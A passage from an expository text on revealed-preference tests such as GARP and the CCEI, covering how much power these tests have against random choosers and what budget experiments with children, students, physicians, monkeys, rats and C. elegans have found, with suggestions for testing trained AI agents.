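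Perhaps the chooser's goal is just to own the same bundles. Echenique tries this reading on a chooser who buys (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5), spending 1 each time. The CCEI is 0.8, which is 20% below the value of 1 for fully consistent choices. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35%, which is the money pump index. The 20% doesn't correspond to anything the chooser could have saved overall.

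Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful version of the waste reading. Leaving aside hair's-breadth differences, a CCEI of 0.9 means two things:

- Some continuous, increasing utility function exists under which the agent could never have saved more than 10% on any choice and still reached the same utility.
- Under every such function, there is at least one choice on which it could have saved 10%.

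The agent with a CCEI of 0.75 chose (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 12 each time. If (5, 2) is at least as good as (2, 5), the agent could have done as well at prices (1, 2) for 9. If (2, 5) is better, it overspent by the same amount at prices (2, 1). So whatever its utility function, it wasted a quarter of at least one budget, though not necessarily of both.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Echenique recommends an earlier version of Polisson and Quah's wording, and Polisson and Quah stress that their definition considers each choice separately. For example, an agent that buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2) has a CCEI of 1, though it could have saved 2 of the 10 it spent by buying the large bundle when prices were low. A CCEI of 0.75 therefore means that on at least one choice the agent could have done as well for a quarter less,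 not that it wastes a quarter of its budget.

The more damaging objection concerns comparisons between agents. Echenique imagines choosers who switch between two sets of preferences. In one example with four goods, a chooser spends only on the first two goods under one set and only on the last two under the other. If the chooser splits the money evenly between the two goods each time, the CCEI is about 0.42. If the chooser instead spends everything on a single good under each set, the two sets are further apart, as measured by the distance between their budget shares, but the CCEI rises to 0.50, so the less stable chooser gets the better score. This result depends on how one measures distance, which Echenique admits is an arbitrary choice. The two sets of preferences also have no goods in common in either case, so it isn't obvious that the second chooser really is less consistent.

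Another of Echenique's examples avoids that doubt. Alice and Bob each make ten choices and have the same two sets of preferences. Alice uses one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.8 because their worst loop is the same. The Houtman-Maks index separates them, because Alice's choices become consistent after removing one, while Bob's require removing five. For a trained agent, the CCEI therefore cannot distinguish a rare glitch from a policy with no stable preference.

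The score also depends on the budgets. In another example with three goods, the same switching chooser has a CCEI of about 0.2 under one pair of price lists and no violation under another. The second pair differs only in which goods have which prices, so a random chooser would fail equally often on both. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if both faced the same budgets.

There is also no natural threshold for passing. Varian once suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", by analogy with the 5% convention in statistics, and acknowledged that the choice had no real basis.

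### How often would a random chooser fail?

A CCEI of 1 is impressive only if the test was hard to pass. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) traces the standard check to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) used such consumers to measure a test's power by generating choices uniformly at random on the budgets in question and counting how often they violate the axiom.

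For the two budgets in the running example, the calculation needs no simulation. The budget lines cross at (4, 4). At prices (1, 2) the chooser can buy anywhere from 0 to 12 units of the first good, and its bundle would have been cheaper under the other budget only if it buys fewer than 4. A uniformly random choice lands there one time in three. By symmetry the same holds at prices (2, 1). A violation requires both, so the random chooser fails with probability

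$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{1}{9}$$

The agent that favours the cheaper good passed this test, but that is almost no evidence that it has consistent preferences, because an agent with no preferences would pass eight times out of nine.

Reinhard Selten's 1991 measure of *predictive success* includes this correction. It is the pass rate minus the *Area*, which is the share of all possible choices that a theory allows, here 8/9. If 95% of agents pass on these two budgets, the theory's predictive success is only 0.06. A pass rate of 60% on a test with an Area of 0.2 would give 0.4, which is much better evidence for the theory even though more agents failed.

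Tolerating small violations makes a test even easier to pass. If the tester accepts any CCEI of 0.95 or more, the random chooser's failure rate on the two budgets falls from 11% to 9%, and with a threshold of 0.8 it falls to 4%. A paper that reports power for exact GARP but judges its agents by a looser threshold overstates how hard its test was to pass.

Uniformly random choices are also a poor model of an inconsistent agent. An inconsistent network might spend nearly all its money on one good, or split it almost evenly every time, and either pattern changes how often its choices produce violations. Gauthier and colleagues describe two alternatives from a 2013 paper by Andreoni and co-authors. One draws the random choices from the distribution of observed choices. The other applies to choices that passed the test and measures how far the budgets would have to change before a violation appeared.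 The agent that chose (8, 2) and (2, 8) had 12 to spend each time and would have needed 18 to buy the other bundle, so its budgets would have to grow by half, which confirms that the test was easy to pass.

### Budgets, prices and goods

Two budgets can produce a violation only if their budget lines cross. If the tester doubles an agent's budget without changing prices, the old budget line lies entirely inside the new one, so any agent passes, whatever it chooses.

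When budgets cross, more similar prices make a random chooser fail more often but limit how large its violations can be. Suppose the prices are (1, *r*) and then (*r*, 1), with equal budgets. The random chooser fails with probability 1/(1 + *r*)², and the lowest possible CCEI is 1/*r*. With *r* at 5, it fails about 3% of the time, and the CCEI can fall to 0.2. With *r* at 1.25, it fails about 20% of the time, but the CCEI can't fall below 0.8. A tester who wants violations to be both frequent and large has to use more budgets.

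Adding budgets raises the test's power because each pair that crosses is another chance to fail. If the random chooser faces each of the two example budgets five times, drawing afresh each time, its failure rate rises from 11% to 75%. But repeating budgets adds no power for many trained agents, so the tester has to vary the prices instead. A frozen policy that picks its action deterministically makes the same choice whenever it faces the same budget.

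Adding goods makes the test easier to pass. Crawford and Tian, who proved that almost any choices pass once there are enough goods, also measured how quickly this happens by simulating random choosers under prices that varied about as much as those in American grocery data. With ten choices, more than 90% of random choosers pass by the time there are nine goods. With fifty choices, it takes more goods to reach such a high pass rate, but 95% still pass at 20 goods.

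Every loop must contain at least one link where the goods were more expensive on average at the prices the agent faced than at the prices where it bought the other bundle. The agent could still have afforded the other bundle only if that bundle was weighted heavily towards the few goods that were relatively cheap. Random spending often produces such a bundle when there are two goods, but rarely when there are 20, because the spending is spread thinly over all of them.

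Crawford and Tian tried several remedies:

- *Less varied prices.* With 25 choices, halving the spread of prices raises the number of goods at which 90% of random choosers pass from 14 to 42.
- *A better fixed set of budgets.* A design from a well-known 2014 experiment, which discards budgets that are small in every direction, still fails 40% of random choosers with 20 goods and 25 choices.
- *Adaptive budgets.* Some experimenters choose each new budget so that the previous bundle is exactly affordable. In the simulations this backfired. With ten goods, 97% of random choosers passed, against 77% under ordinary random budgets, because one extreme price list can push the next budget so far out or in that the lines hardly cross.
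- *Grouping the goods.* With 24 goods and ten choices, practically every random chooser passes GARP. If the tester also requires consistency within each of six groups of four goods, at most 7% pass.

Grouping works so well because it tests a stronger hypothesis, that each group is weakly separable from the others. An agent can fail that test and still have perfectly consistent preferences. Using two or three goods and many prices is simpler for someone designing a test from scratch.

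A tester who needs only a lower bound on the test's power can skip the simulation and use the simple algebraic formulas in Aizcorbe's *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (1991).

### Telling a score from chance

A test's power can be calculated before any agent takes it. Once an agent has a score, the tester can also calculate how often random choices would produce one at least as good. On the two example budgets, the probability that a random chooser's CCEI falls below *e* is ((2*e* − 1)/3)², for *e* between 0.5 and 1. At 0.75 this is 1 in 36, so the agent that favours the more expensive good did worse than about 97% of random choosers. It systematically buys what costs more rather than choosing at random, and this habit contradicts any fixed preference between the goods.

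Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. Economists ordinarily assume that a consumer maximises utility until the data contradict it, so a weak test favours the conclusion that the consumer is rational. They instead assume that the consumer behaves randomly, and reject that assumption only on strong evidence of approximate maximisation. A weak test then leaves the question open, which seems the right default for a network that nobody has shown to have preferences.

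*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the tester keeps the budgets fixed and shuffles the chooser's budget shares among them. For example, a round in which the chooser spent 80% on food might swap shares with one in which it spent 30%. The tester does this 10,000 times and computes a CCEI for each shuffled version. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores exceed the real one, the chooser counts as an approximate utility maximiser. Shuffling is a fairer comparison than uniformly random choice because it keeps the chooser's habits, such as a general fondness for one good, and removes only the connection between its spending and the prices.

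The method can be uninformative for simple policies. The one-line program that spends half of every budget on each good has the same shares in every round, so shuffling them changes nothing and all the scores are equal. The program is perfectly consistent, but the comparison can't distinguish its consistency from the effect of its fixed shares. The test is equally uninformative with only two choices, because the shares can be arranged in just two ways.

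Gauthier and colleagues ask how many choices a tester must collect to detect, with a given probability, an agent whose behaviour differs from every utility maximiser's by at least ε. They assume that the agent's choices change smoothly, with a known limit on how fast the chosen bundle can move as prices and budget change. If the tester draws enough budgets at random, any smooth rule that fits the observed choices must be close to the agent's real rule everywhere. So if the real rule is far from utility maximisation, no smooth utility-maximising rule can fit the choices, and the agent fails the test.

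The number of choices that suffices for the guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε to the power of the number of goods plus three, where ε is the size of the departure to be detected. With four goods, halving ε multiplies that number by more than a hundred. The paper describes its theorems as a foundation, not a ready-made procedure. In its simulations with four goods, modest samples were enough to catch large departures from maximisation, but small ones required many choices. Testing narrower hypotheses, such as expected utility, took far fewer.

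Sample size is less of an obstacle with simulated agents than with people, because a simulated agent can easily supply the choices needed. The smoothness assumption is a bigger obstacle. A value-based agent switches abruptly from one action to another when the second action's estimated value overtakes the first's, so its chosen bundle can jump after a tiny change in price. Even a perfectly consistent agent will do this if it treats two goods as interchangeable, moving its whole budget as soon as the other good becomes cheaper.

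### What to report

Echenique advises researchers to report several measures together. For trained agents, the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index are always worth reporting. The CCEI is the most widely used index, so it allows comparison with published results for people and other choosers, provided the budgets are similar. The Houtman-Maks index shows whether a low CCEI comes from one bad choice or many. If exact ties are possible, a CCEI of 1 does not prove that the choices are consistent, so researchers should also report the plain GARP result and the largest money pump.

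The most useful measure of the test's power is the full distribution of CCEI scores for uniformly random choosers on exactly the budgets the agent faced, with repeated budgets counted once if the policy is deterministic. It shows how often random choosers would fail at any passing mark and how unusual the agent's score would be if it chose at random. The shuffled-share comparison should accompany it whenever the agent's shares vary. For the agent that bought (2, 5) and (5, 2), the entry would read: fails GARP; CCEI 0.75; one of two choices kept; random choosers fail 11% of the time and score below 0.75 about 3% of the time.

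## What have budget experiments with people found?

Few people satisfy GARP exactly over dozens of budgets, but most come much closer than random choosers do. Economists have tested schoolchildren, students, doctors and national samples by asking them to divide budgets between snacks, between themselves and a stranger, or between gambles.

### Eleven menus of crisps and juice

Harbaugh and colleagues gave their menus of crisps and juice to 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 economics undergraduates. Each participant chose a bundle from each of 11 menus, then went through the menus again and could change any choice.

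The share with no violations was 26% among the seven-year-olds, 62% among the eleven-year-olds and 65% among the undergraduates. On average, 4.3 of a seven-year-old's choices were involved in a violation, about twice as many as in either older group, while choosers who picked at random from each menu averaged 8.9. The seven-year-olds' violations were seldom large, however. Their mean CCEI was 0.93, close to the 0.96 of the eleven-year-olds and the 0.94 of the undergraduates, and well above the 0.65 of the random choosers.

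Harbaugh and colleagues chose undergraduates as a comparison group after first trying graduate students and staff in economics, who knew the theory and cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most of them picked bundles with only one of the goods because they knew that this would pass, since someone who always takes as much juice as possible, for example, cannot violate the theory.

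Other researchers have reused the 11-menu design, for example with milk and cookies in *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*. Some early experiments gave less orderly results. In 1997 Reinhard Sippel had 42 students spend ten budgets on eight goods, and 24 of the students violated GARP. In 1973 Raymond Battalio and co-authors changed the prices at a psychiatric hospital's shop and found that 5% to 50% of patients violated the axioms, depending on how one allows for errors in the purchase records. Automatic logging of a simulated agent's choices avoids that uncertainty.

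### Sharing money with a stranger

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether generosity can follow from stable preferences. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and another student. In some rounds a token was worth three points if kept and one if given away, and in others the reverse was true. Most students faced eight budgets, and a final group of 34 faced eleven. Only 18 students violated GARP, whereas random choices would have violated it 78% of the time with eight budgets and 95% with eleven.

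Of those 18 violators, 14 had a CCEI of 1. As with the agent that bought (2, 5) and then (4, 4), an arbitrarily small change would have removed their violations. Such violations were easy to make because some budgets had an option in common. For example, a student could keep exactly 120 points with either 40 tokens worth three points each or 60 tokens worth two points each. Suppose a student keeps all 120 points in the 60-token round, but in the 40-token round keeps 90 points and gives away 10. This contradicts the choice in the 60-token round, where the split of 90 and 10 would have used only 55 tokens. The economists Murphy and Banerjee reviewed four studies and found that in three of them, most violations had a CCEI of 1.

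Andreoni and Miller also tested the assumption that more is better. In an extra task, students in the final group received fixed splits, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for another student, and chose how much each token was worth. At ten cents a token, they would get $1 and the other student would get $13, while at zero both would get nothing. About 23% gave up some of their own money to reduce the other student's payment, so for them more was not always better. A GARP test based on the assumption that more is better can mistake such preferences for inconsistency.

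The low failure rate also depended on the prices. In a later sharing experiment with more extreme relative prices, roughly 70% of participants violated GARP.

### Fifty budgets on a screen

*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) made it practical to collect many more choices from each person by drawing the budget line on a computer screen and letting participants click on any point along it. The 93 participants, students and staff at Berkeley, each divided 50 budgets between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted, so an equal split avoided the risk of putting everything in one account. The computer also chose each budget line at random, so the lines crossed often.

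In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) later used the same method online with 1,182 adults from the Dutch general public, who each faced 25 budgets. Their mean CCEI was 0.881, compared with 0.954 at Berkeley, even though the Berkeley participants faced twice as many budgets.

In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* (2022), Li, Casalino and colleagues asked 284 American physicians to divide 50 budgets between themselves and an anonymous member of the public. The physicians' mean CCEI was 0.96 and their median was 0.998. A broad sample of 993 American adults had averaged 0.86 on the same task, and 25,000 simulated choosers who picked points uniformly at random averaged 0.60.

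Few people satisfy GARP in harder tests. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, though the mean CCEI was 0.870. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019), Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues scanned the brains of 33 people while each made 108 choices between gambles. All 33 violated GARP.

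| Participants | Source | Goods | Budgets | Satisfied GARP | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 seven-year-olds | Harbaugh and colleagues | 2 | 11 | 26% | 0.93 |
| 55 undergraduates | Harbaugh and colleagues | 2 | 11 | 65% | 0.94 |
| 176 students | Andreoni and Miller | 2 | 8 or 11 | 90% | 0.998 |
| 93 students and staff | Choi and colleagues | 2 | 50 | – | 0.95 |
| 1,182 Dutch adults | Choi and colleagues | 2 | 25 | – | 0.88 |
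| 284 physicians | Li and colleagues | 2 | 50 | – | 0.96 |
| 154 people | Aguiar and Kashaev | 3 | 50 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 33 people in a scanner | Kurtz-David and colleagues | 2 | 108 | 0% | 0.94 |

The undergraduates with 11 menus and the people in the scanner with 108 budgets have the same mean CCEI, but the scanner result is much more impressive. Adding choices can lower a CCEI but never raise it, and random choosers score about 0.65 on the 11 menus and 0.48 on the 108 budgets. The share of people who satisfy GARP exactly is also hard to interpret without the number of choices in the test.

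Choices that violate GARP can still be predictable. Aguiar and Kashaev further trained a general-purpose forecasting network on simulated shoppers whose choices satisfied GARP. Its error in predicting the 154 people's next bundle fell by 31%, although most of those people were inconsistent. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the simulated shoppers' consistency and how much from training on examples of how spending responds to prices.

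### Who scores higher?

In the Dutch sample, high-income participants scored 0.033 higher than low-income ones, and the more educated scored 0.026 higher than the less educated. Older participants scored 0.051 lower than younger ones, and women 0.024 lower than men. Li and colleagues, however, found no relation between age and CCEI among American adults, though they too found higher scores among people with higher incomes. Among children, consistency improved between the ages of seven and eleven and then levelled off. Among the 37 eleven-year-olds for whom Harbaugh and colleagues had mathematics results, those with better results had slightly fewer violations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

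In the best-known finding, Choi and colleagues studied 517 Dutch households and found that a CCEI one standard deviation higher for the person who handled the finances was associated with about 18% more wealth, after controlling for income, education and family structure. Adding the household's income from earlier years barely changed the estimate. They conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. However, the evidence was weaker when they analysed wealth in euros instead of on a logarithmic scale, and the correlation could come from some other trait that helps people both to save and to use the computer interface well.

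A person's score also predicts their next score poorly. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, had people take the same sharing task twice and estimated how much of the variation in CCEI came from lasting differences between people. The estimates ranged from 28% to 63%, depending on the experiment and on how the screen presented the budgets. They ranged from 7% to 41% when the researchers compared different presentations of the same task. The population average predicted a person's second score better than their first score did.

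Nitsch and colleagues attribute this more to a lack of variation between people than to noisy measurement. Most people score high, so there is little difference to detect. The CCEI is therefore better at distinguishing people from random choosers than at ranking people. The link with wealth could still hold, since random error in a score usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

### What causes the violations?

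Choi and colleagues suggest three causes of the inconsistent choices in the Dutch study: mistakes in calculating or carrying out a choice, simple rules people adopt to avoid a hard problem, and changes in unrecorded factors that affect what they want.

Clumsiness in moving the pointer seems to explain little of people's inconsistency. Kurtz-David and colleagues asked participants to move the pointer to a marked spot on the line and, in a separate task, to a given pair of numbers. Inaccuracy in these tasks correlated only weakly with inconsistency in the main experiment (0.14 and 0.11), although the sample of at most 33 people was too small to rule out a moderate link.

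Nitsch and colleagues showed 97 people a random selection of their earlier choices and let them revise any they wished. Mean CCEI fell slightly, by 0.025 in one block of choices and 0.013 in the other, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause of inconsistency. Distracting people by making them memorise a number while they divided budgets worsened their performance on reasoning tasks but did not measurably reduce their consistency.

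It isn't clear that people regard their own inconsistent choices as mistakes. A 2022 experiment asked participants whether they wanted to follow certain rules of consistent choice, then let those who had endorsed a rule and broken it revise their choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modified that experiment and found evidence that the original design had made the rules look more attractive than they were.

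Kurtz-David and colleagues propose that the brain's estimates of value are noisy. For each choice, they measured how much better a utility function fitted a person's choices after removing that choice. Brain regions that track value were more active during the choices that fitted worst. This follows from their model. Suppose one gamble is worth 4 to a person on average and another is worth 2, and both estimates fluctuate. The person picks the worse gamble only when its estimate is unusually high, so activity that follows the estimate will be high too.

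The finding depends on the measure of inconsistency. When the researchers counted GARP violations instead of fitting a utility function, they found no such link, perhaps because leaving out a single choice usually left the count unchanged. *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making* (Li, Ball and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on charitable giving in which participants received a weak current through that brain region. When the current ran in one direction, participants had a mean CCEI of 0.94, against 0.84 for people who received a sham treatment. When it ran the other way, the mean was 0.82, which was not significantly different from the sham. More precise estimates of value could explain the improvement, but so could better attention, which the region also helps to regulate.

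A frozen policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value has no noise of this kind, so any GARP violation must come from what it learned or from something the tester didn't record.

People's choices can also appear inconsistent because the record leaves out something relevant. *For Love or Reward?* describes an experiment in which participants shared money with their parents and with strangers. The money pump index was small when the researchers analysed the two kinds of giving separately. The violations became much more severe when they pooled the choices as if the recipient made no difference, though few people would call it irrational to treat a parent and a stranger differently.

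### Simple rules and dominated choices

High scores can also be hard to interpret. Of Andreoni and Miller's 176 students, 76 followed one of three simple rules exactly. Forty kept everything, 25 gave both people equal payments, and 11 gave every token to whoever would get more points for it. Each rule fits a utility function, so all 76 satisfied GARP. They may have cared about money, equality or the total payment, or they may have wanted to get through the task quickly. Choi and colleagues note that people may satisfy GARP in a complex problem because they fall back on a simple rule, in which case their choices may not reveal their real preferences.

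One of the 2007 participants appeared to combine two rules. This person put everything in the cheaper account when prices were very unequal, as someone indifferent to risk would, but split the tokens almost equally when prices were similar, as if unwilling to take any risk. No standard expected-utility model fits both habits, but a utility function that gives special weight to the safe bundle can. Such a function is consistent with GARP, so apparent switching between rules does not necessarily violate it.

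Some consistent choices are hard to defend whatever a person's taste for risk. If two accounts are equally likely to pay out, putting more in the expensive account is worse than putting the same amount in the cheap one. Yet a person who always puts everything in the first account, whatever the prices, gets a CCEI of 1.

To detect this in the Dutch data, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two prices and the two quantities swapped. Because the accounts are equally likely to pay, a bundle and its mirror image are the same gamble. Suppose someone with a budget of 12 buys (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). This choice alone cannot violate GARP, but adding its mirror image, (5, 2) at prices (2, 1), gives the two choices of the agent that favours the more expensive good, whose CCEI was 0.75.

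With the mirror images included, the Dutch participants' mean CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Some decline was likely anyway, because the combined list has twice as many choices. Adding mirror images also makes sense only when the goods are interchangeable by design, which crisps and juice are not, because a person may prefer one.

Letting people leave part of the budget unspent can also expose poor choices. Li, Ball and colleagues did this in their giving experiment, and participants chose a point below the budget line in about two to four of the 50 rounds, on average. The Berkeley and Dutch experiments allowed only points on the line, which made the program easier to use but ruled out this error.

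### Designing a test for other choosers

These experiments suggest that a test of any chooser, whether a person or a program, should use many crossing budgets and avoid lines that meet at an endpoint, where extreme choices easily produce ties. Ordinary purchases can also be tested, but the data take longer to collect. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* compared experimental choices with supermarket shopping, and used only shoppers with 24 consecutive months of records to give the test enough power. Its experiment needed only 22 choices from each person.

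Simulating more than one kind of random chooser is also useful, because people avoid some parts of the budget line, and a comparison that ignores this makes the test look harder than it is. When Harbaugh and colleagues drew random choices from the bundles that participants had picked, the random choosers' mean CCEI rose from 0.65 to 0.75. With Andreoni and Miller's eleven budgets, the same change lowered the random choosers' failure rate from 95% to 86%.

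Some budgets should appear more than once if the chooser's behaviour can vary. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) point to a large body of experiments in which people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again. Repetition helps to distinguish choosers who repeat the same contradictory answers every time from those who answer the same question differently, which may come from noise around a stable preference or from indifference.

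Finally, the tester should analyse each chooser separately. When Andreoni and Miller's students had 60 tokens, each worth one point to either person, they gave away 14.6 on average. That average describes neither the 40 students who never gave anything nor the 25 who always equalised the payments. Averaging the choices of several networks trained from different starting weights could also describe a preference that none of them has.

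## What have choice experiments with animals found?

Rats, monkeys and worms trade one good for another in an orderly way, and most of their choices fit stable preferences. But several species, including the same worm species, also make choices that no fixed ranking of the options can explain. Experimenters require lever presses, effort or time in exchange for each good, instead of money.

### Paying in lever presses

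An experimenter can give a rat a budget by limiting how many times it may press its levers. Each lever delivers a different good, and the good's price is the number of presses needed for one unit. Economists began running such experiments on rats and pigeons in the 1970s. *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1975) found that the animals consumed more of the goods whose prices fell and less of those whose prices rose. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio) describes this work alongside experiments in token economies, such as the psychiatric hospital where Battalio changed the prices in the shop.

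A price rise also makes an animal poorer, so buying less of the more expensive good is not enough to show consistent preferences. The experimenter can compensate by adjusting the budget until the animal can just afford what it bought before. Suppose a rat has 12 presses and buys four units of each good, written (4, 4), when the first good costs 1 press and the second costs 2. If the experimenter swaps the prices, (4, 4) still costs 12 presses, so the budget can stay the same. If the rat then switches to (5, 2), it buys more of the good that became more expensive and violates GARP, because it could have bought that bundle for 9 presses before the swap. Switching to (2, 8) would not violate GARP, because that bundle would have cost 18 presses before the swap, more than the rat had.

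In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues report that animals bought less of a good as its price rose, both with and without compensation. Only the result with compensation bears on consistency, because without compensation a consistent animal may buy more of a good when its price rises. For example, a rat that gets most of its fluid from a cheap, bitter drink may have to give up a sweeter, more expensive one when the bitter drink's price rises, and then replace the lost fluid by drinking more of the bitter one. Battalio, Kagel and Carl Kogut reported such a case in rats in 1991.

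In the 1975 study, large changes in the relative prices of essential goods severely disrupted the animals' behaviour. In the later experiments, essential goods were complements, so when the price of one rose, the animals also consumed less of the other. When the price of an inessential good rose, consumption of the other good either stayed the same or increased. An experimenter who makes water very expensive may therefore be testing a thirsty animal in one condition and a comfortable one in the next, and their preferences may differ. Inessential goods are safer for a consistency test than essential ones.

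### Monkeys choosing between juices

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, used no prices or budgets. Two rhesus monkeys repeatedly chose between two pictures on a touch screen. Each picture stood for a bundle of two drinks, such as blackcurrant and grape juice, and the height of a bar showed the quantity of each. The monkeys obtained either bundle with a single reach, whereas with lever presses the number of movements depends on what the animal buys, which makes brain recordings harder to interpret. Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, gave the same reason for omitting budgets when they compared monkeys with people choosing between milkshakes.

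The researchers varied one drink in one bundle until a monkey chose each bundle half the time. They found more than 900 of these indifference points. In some choices, one monkey gave up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice, so it treated grape juice as worth about twice as much. The monkeys' choices varied from trial to trial, and the researchers counted a bundle as preferred if the monkey chose it more than half the time.

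They then tested whether the preferences formed a consistent order. In their most demanding test, 0.4% to 8.5% of the monkeys' choices, on average, were for the bundle that should have ranked lower, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. They also computed an index modelled on the CCEI, with values from 0.83 to 1. They calculated it by reducing the quantities in a pair of test bundles until the contradiction disappeared, so it isn't comparable with the scores of people who divided budgets. In another test, adding a third bundle to the menu didn't change the monkeys' favourite.

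These monkeys had months of practice with a fixed range of rewards. In an early test, an inexperienced monkey had different indifference points depending on which end of the range the researchers started from. The difference did not reappear in monkeys with several months of experience. Practice may therefore have produced some of the consistency, and a trained agent might likewise be consistent only among bundles used in its training.

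Utility theory adds further conditions when the options are gambles. One is *continuity*, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A chooser that always takes the larger possible reward, and considers probability only to break ties, ranks its options consistently but violates continuity. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, found that four monkeys satisfied the condition, trading the size of a reward against its probability.

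### A worm between two streams of food

Katzen and colleagues gave *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, something much closer to a budget. They clamped each worm by its midsection at the boundary between two streams of bacteria, leaving its head free to move between them. The streams carried different species, and worms grow faster on one than on the other. Electrodes recorded every contraction of the worm's throat, called a pump, and a camera recorded which stream its head was in.

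The researchers treated pumps as money. If a worm swallows *d* cells per pump, each cell costs 1/*d* pumps, so doubling the density halves the price. A worm has only one mouth, so it can't spend the same pump on both streams. Worms varied widely in how often they pumped, so the researchers treated each worm's total as a budget of 1 and measured the share it spent on each food. A worm that spent 40% of its pumps on the better food at density 1 and 60% on the other at density 3 would have consumed 0.4 units of the better food and 1.8 of the other.

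When worms were offered one food at a time, a 1% rise in its price reduced consumption by roughly 2%. When offered both foods, they generally favoured the better one, but used most of their pumps on the other when the better food was dilute enough. The researchers found no GARP violations in the average choice on each of seven budget lines, whether or not the worms had eaten both foods before.

Random choices would have passed the test on the seven lines with probability 0.87, so its power was only 13%. Katzen and colleagues therefore used 11 lines from experiments with people, which random choices would pass with probability 0.06. They fitted a curve to the worms' average choices and used it to predict what worms would do on the 11 lines, rather than running worms on them. They found no violations in the predictions.

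Those predictions could hardly have violated GARP. The curve gave the share of pumps spent on the better food as a function of its relative price, and its formula made that share rise whenever the food became relatively cheaper. Katzen and colleagues themselves prove that any such rule satisfies GARP when there are two goods. If two budget lines cross and the better food is relatively cheaper on the second, the worm violates GARP only if it takes more of that food than the crossing point offers on the first line, and less than it offers on the second. But the worm spends at least as large a share of its pumps on the better food on the second line, and any given share buys more of it there. The worm therefore gets more of the better food on the second line, so it cannot violate GARP.

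The agent that chose (2, 5) and then (5, 2) breaks this rule. It spent a sixth of its budget on the first good when that good was cheap and five sixths when it was expensive. Following the rule guarantees consistency, but an agent can break it and still be consistent. Katzen and colleagues show the choices of one person who did so.

The proof shows how such a small nervous system could pass the test. A worm only has to favour a food more as that food becomes relatively denser, without comparing bundles or remembering earlier choices. Katzen and colleagues suggest that its sensory neurons could achieve this by adjusting each swing of the head. A trained network could easily learn such a simple rule, so passing a test with two goods would be weak evidence that it plans.

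It isn't clear what the worms were maximising, if anything. A worm maximising its intake of the better food, its total intake, or its growth under a simple model would have spent all its pumps in one stream, but the real worms took mixtures. A standard economic utility function with a taste for variety fitted the average choices well, but slow senses and the momentum of a swinging head might also explain them. Katzen and colleagues also recorded from AWC, a type of neuron that senses food, and found that its activity tracked neither the utility of the chosen mixture nor the worm's preference. In monkeys, by contrast, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, found neurons that responded about equally to different bundles the animal valued equally, and more strongly to bundles it valued more.

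Experimenters can also vary effort without changing the food's density. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments, which are harder to swallow but equally nutritious. At equal densities, about 55% of the worms that had settled on a food were on the normal bacteria. When the filaments were twice as dense, about 58% were on the filaments, and when they were one and a half times as dense, the worms split evenly. The researchers inferred that the extra effort cut the food's value by a third, and this figure correctly predicted an even split at two other pairs of densities. The worms seem to have made this trade-off by leaving the harder food more often, which again requires no direct comparison of the two foods.

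### What averages can hide

Each worm in the budget experiment faced only one budget line, so the experiment couldn't test whether individual worms choose consistently. The result applies to the averages of groups of 6 to 28 worms. When the researchers added random variation to their predictions for the 11 lines, the simulated choices still passed the consistency test at least 98% of the time. But they based the amount of variation on the uncertainty of the group averages, and individual worms' choices vary about two to five times as much.

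Averaging choices across individuals can hide inconsistency in many of them, or create inconsistency when all of them are consistent. The table shows two pairs of agents, each with a budget of 12.

| Chooser | At prices (1, 2) | At prices (2, 1) | Satisfies GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | (2, 5) | (5, 2) | no |
| Agent B | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | yes |
| Average of A and B | (7, 2.5) | (2.5, 7) | yes |
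| Agent C | (0, 6) | (3, 6) | yes |
| Agent D | (6, 3) | (6, 0) | yes |
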